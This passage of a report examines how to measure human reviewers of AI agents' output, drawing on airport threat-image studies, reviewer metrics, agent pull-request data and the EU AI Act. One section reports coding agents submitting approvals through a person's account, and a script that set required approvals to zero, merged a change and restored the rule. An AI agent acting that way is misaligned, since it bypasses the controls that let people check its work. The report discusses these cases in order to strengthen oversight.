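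Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 of these images from a European airport. Screeners there had found 88% of the planted threats, but 34% of the images were unrealistic by the raters' scores. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object or lay at an odd angle. Others showed a threat where no terrorist would hide it, such as a gun on top of a small purse.

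Unrealistic images are probably easier to spot, so the 88% figure likely overstates the share of real threats screeners would find. But even if screeners had caught every unrealistic image, they would still have caught about 82% of the others.

Raters judged 65% of the images unrealistic when the threat lay among loose items in a tray, but only 8% when it was inside a bag. A planted fault may look more natural in a long database design than in a ten-line script. The researchers still advise airports to keep planting some threats in trays, because screeners might otherwise stop paying attention to trays. They consider the scores better for comparing screeners than for estimating how many real threats get through, and screeners with higher scores also do better on a certification test.

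The airport showed each stored threat about 376 times a year on average, across its whole staff. Riz à Porta and colleagues did not measure whether screeners came to recognise the repeated threats.

Secrecy can also fail. Grover's US Senate testimony, *Aviation Security* (2016), describes the Transportation Security Administration's (TSA) covert tests, in which people try to carry prohibited items through a checkpoint. Local staff normally ran the tests. When a contractor ran them at 40 airports, screeners did worse than before. TSA was still looking for the causes, but the first results seemed to confirm its suspicion that the local tests had not stayed secret. The billing company should therefore keep the engineer's own team from choosing her seeds or knowing when they will come.

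A seeding programme also needs maintenance. Nearly 14% of US airports reported no image-projection results in fiscal year 2013, and software problems had kept the feature off for long periods on some new X-ray machines. GAO's *Aviation Security*, the audit behind Grover's testimony, reports that TSA later judged the planted images effective for keeping screeners alert but not for designing training, because the system inserts them at random.

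### Other measures of a reviewer

Getting a precise answer from seeds takes months, so a company also needs quicker warnings. Besides a cap on each reviewer's load, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists six things to track. The table applies them to the billing engineer.

| Measure | Possible warning sign | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Queue age | Handoffs wait longer every week | She can shorten the queue by skimming |
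| Approvals per hour | Ten, when a proper review takes half an hour | Some handoffs need little reading |
| Dwell time, or how long she has the work open | 40 seconds for a whole database design | An open window doesn't show that she is reading |
| Escalation rate, or how often she refers work to someone else | No referrals during the hardest episodes | She may know the answers herself |
| Override rate, or how often she overrules the agent | A fall whenever she is busy | It also falls when the agent improves |
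| Seeded-error detection | A fall over the course of a day | The seeds may be easier than real faults |

The override rate has the same flaw as the approval rate, since it depends on both the agent's quality and the reviewer's. Dwell time is better at revealing a bad review than at confirming a good one. Nobody can check 600 database fields in 40 seconds, but a reviewer who takes an hour may have spent part of it on something else. Managers should be careful about setting targets for these measures, because an engineer who has to reach a minimum dwell time can leave the window open without reviewing anything.

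The framework also suggests testing whether reviewers understand what they approved, much as the audits Bodkin and colleagues propose would. The company would pick some finished jobs and ask the reviewer what happened, why, on what evidence, and where someone could have intervened. It would record how accurate she was, how long she took, which handoffs she overlooked and how confident she felt.

### Whose approval it was

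These measures assume that the engineer gave the verdicts in the log. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) found that his own company couldn't establish this. He is the technical lead at Bashi AI, a London startup that builds credit-analysis software, and he ran many Claude Code sessions through his own account on GitHub, where the company keeps its code. The company was preparing for an audit of its controls and planned to offer GitHub's record of approvals as evidence that a second person had examined each change.

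Between 3 and 16 October 2026, developers and their agents merged 263 changes into the main code, not counting automatic updates by a bot. Every change had an approval from an account other than the author's, but for 71 of them (27%) the only such approval was one that an agent had submitted through Manji's account. He had made some of those decisions himself and left others to the agents without recording which, so the approvals don't show whether a person made the decision. If the company had planted faults in those 71 changes, it might have measured the agent's detection rate and credited it to Manji.

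The other 192 approvals came from engineers' accounts. One of the two engineers said that agents read the changes and drafted the reviews. That engineer then checked the agents' findings and decided what to post. Both engineers thought their reviews mattered most when they tested a change against something outside it. In one case, a test passed the automatic checks but failed in three of five runs on the engineer's machine.

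The conditions on an approval can also get lost. Shortly after the study period, an engineer approved two changes on condition that somebody fix a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub recorded both as ordinary approvals, and the changes were merged without the fix. A reviewer who has a condition should therefore reject the work until the agent has met it.

The agents could also change the approval rule itself. In late September, before the rule was continuously in force, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged a change and restored the rule ten seconds later. Manji recommends giving agents their own identities, counting only people's approvals and letting only people change the rules. He also wants people to record their decisions through a channel that agents can't use. His team had not yet tried most of these measures. The case covers a single startup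 with three engineers. Manji directed the agents, managed the two engineers he surveyed and chose which incidents to record. Still, any company whose agents use people's accounts could have the same gap in its records.

### What a merge or rejection reveals

The outcome may reveal little about the work, even when a person clearly made the decision. For *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues started with 11,048 closed pull requests by coding agents, removed those without human comments, and inspected 717 of the rest by hand.

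| Rejected pull requests (353) | Share |
|---|---|
| Clear failure by the agent, such as failing tests | 35.7% |
| Workflow reason, such as a duplicate or inactivity | 31.2% |
| No visible reason | 33.1% |

A company that counted every rejection as an agent's mistake would therefore overstate the number of mistakes, perhaps by a large factor. Its comparisons between agents would also be less accurate, because clear failures accounted for 48% of rejections for OpenAI's Codex but only 24% for Devin, which had more of its work rejected for workflow reasons.

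Of the 364 merged pull requests, 79.1% showed neither a revision after feedback nor a correction by the reviewer. Some reviewers may have read the work closely and found nothing to change, while others may have barely looked. The sample came from popular open-source projects, where people close unwanted work for many reasons, so the shares at the billing company would differ. The company could avoid much of this uncertainty by asking the engineer to record why she rejected each piece of work and what she checked before each approval.

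### What European law asks for

Some organisations will need to show a regulator that their human oversight works. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, this requirement applies from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices and machinery. The National Law Review reports that an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the first date from 2 August 2026. The listed uses include credit assessment, employment and law enforcement, but probably not a billing migration.

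Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Awareness may not be enough, since teaching Skitka's students about the bias reduced only one of its two kinds of error. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the law's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, the company that uses a system usually decides how many cases each reviewer gets.

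Compliance will also be hard to test. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still hard to define when oversight is effective, or when overseers have recognised their own automation bias. Article 14 is more specific about remote biometric identification, generally requiring two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. But a log could contain two confirmations even if neither person had looked closely.

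Ben Green has a more basic objection to laws of this kind. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and argued that people cannot do the oversight these policies require. He also argued that the policies legitimise flawed systems, because the presence of a person makes a system seem safe and lets government agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for harm. Green proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would then review the case before the agency could go ahead.

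One reply is that poor oversight often results from poor design and working conditions, which the law can change. Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), accepts that human overseers are unreliable and proposes principles for building institutions that account for this. Another reply is that Article 14 requires effective oversight, so a regulator could reject a reviewer who approves everything without reading it. That reply holds only if regulators ask for evidence such as detection rates, not just proof that somebody clicked "approve".

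Green's objection is hardest to answer where nobody has measured what reviewers catch. Seeding realistic errors could provide some of the evidence he asks for, but it can't show that an agency should use the algorithm at all.
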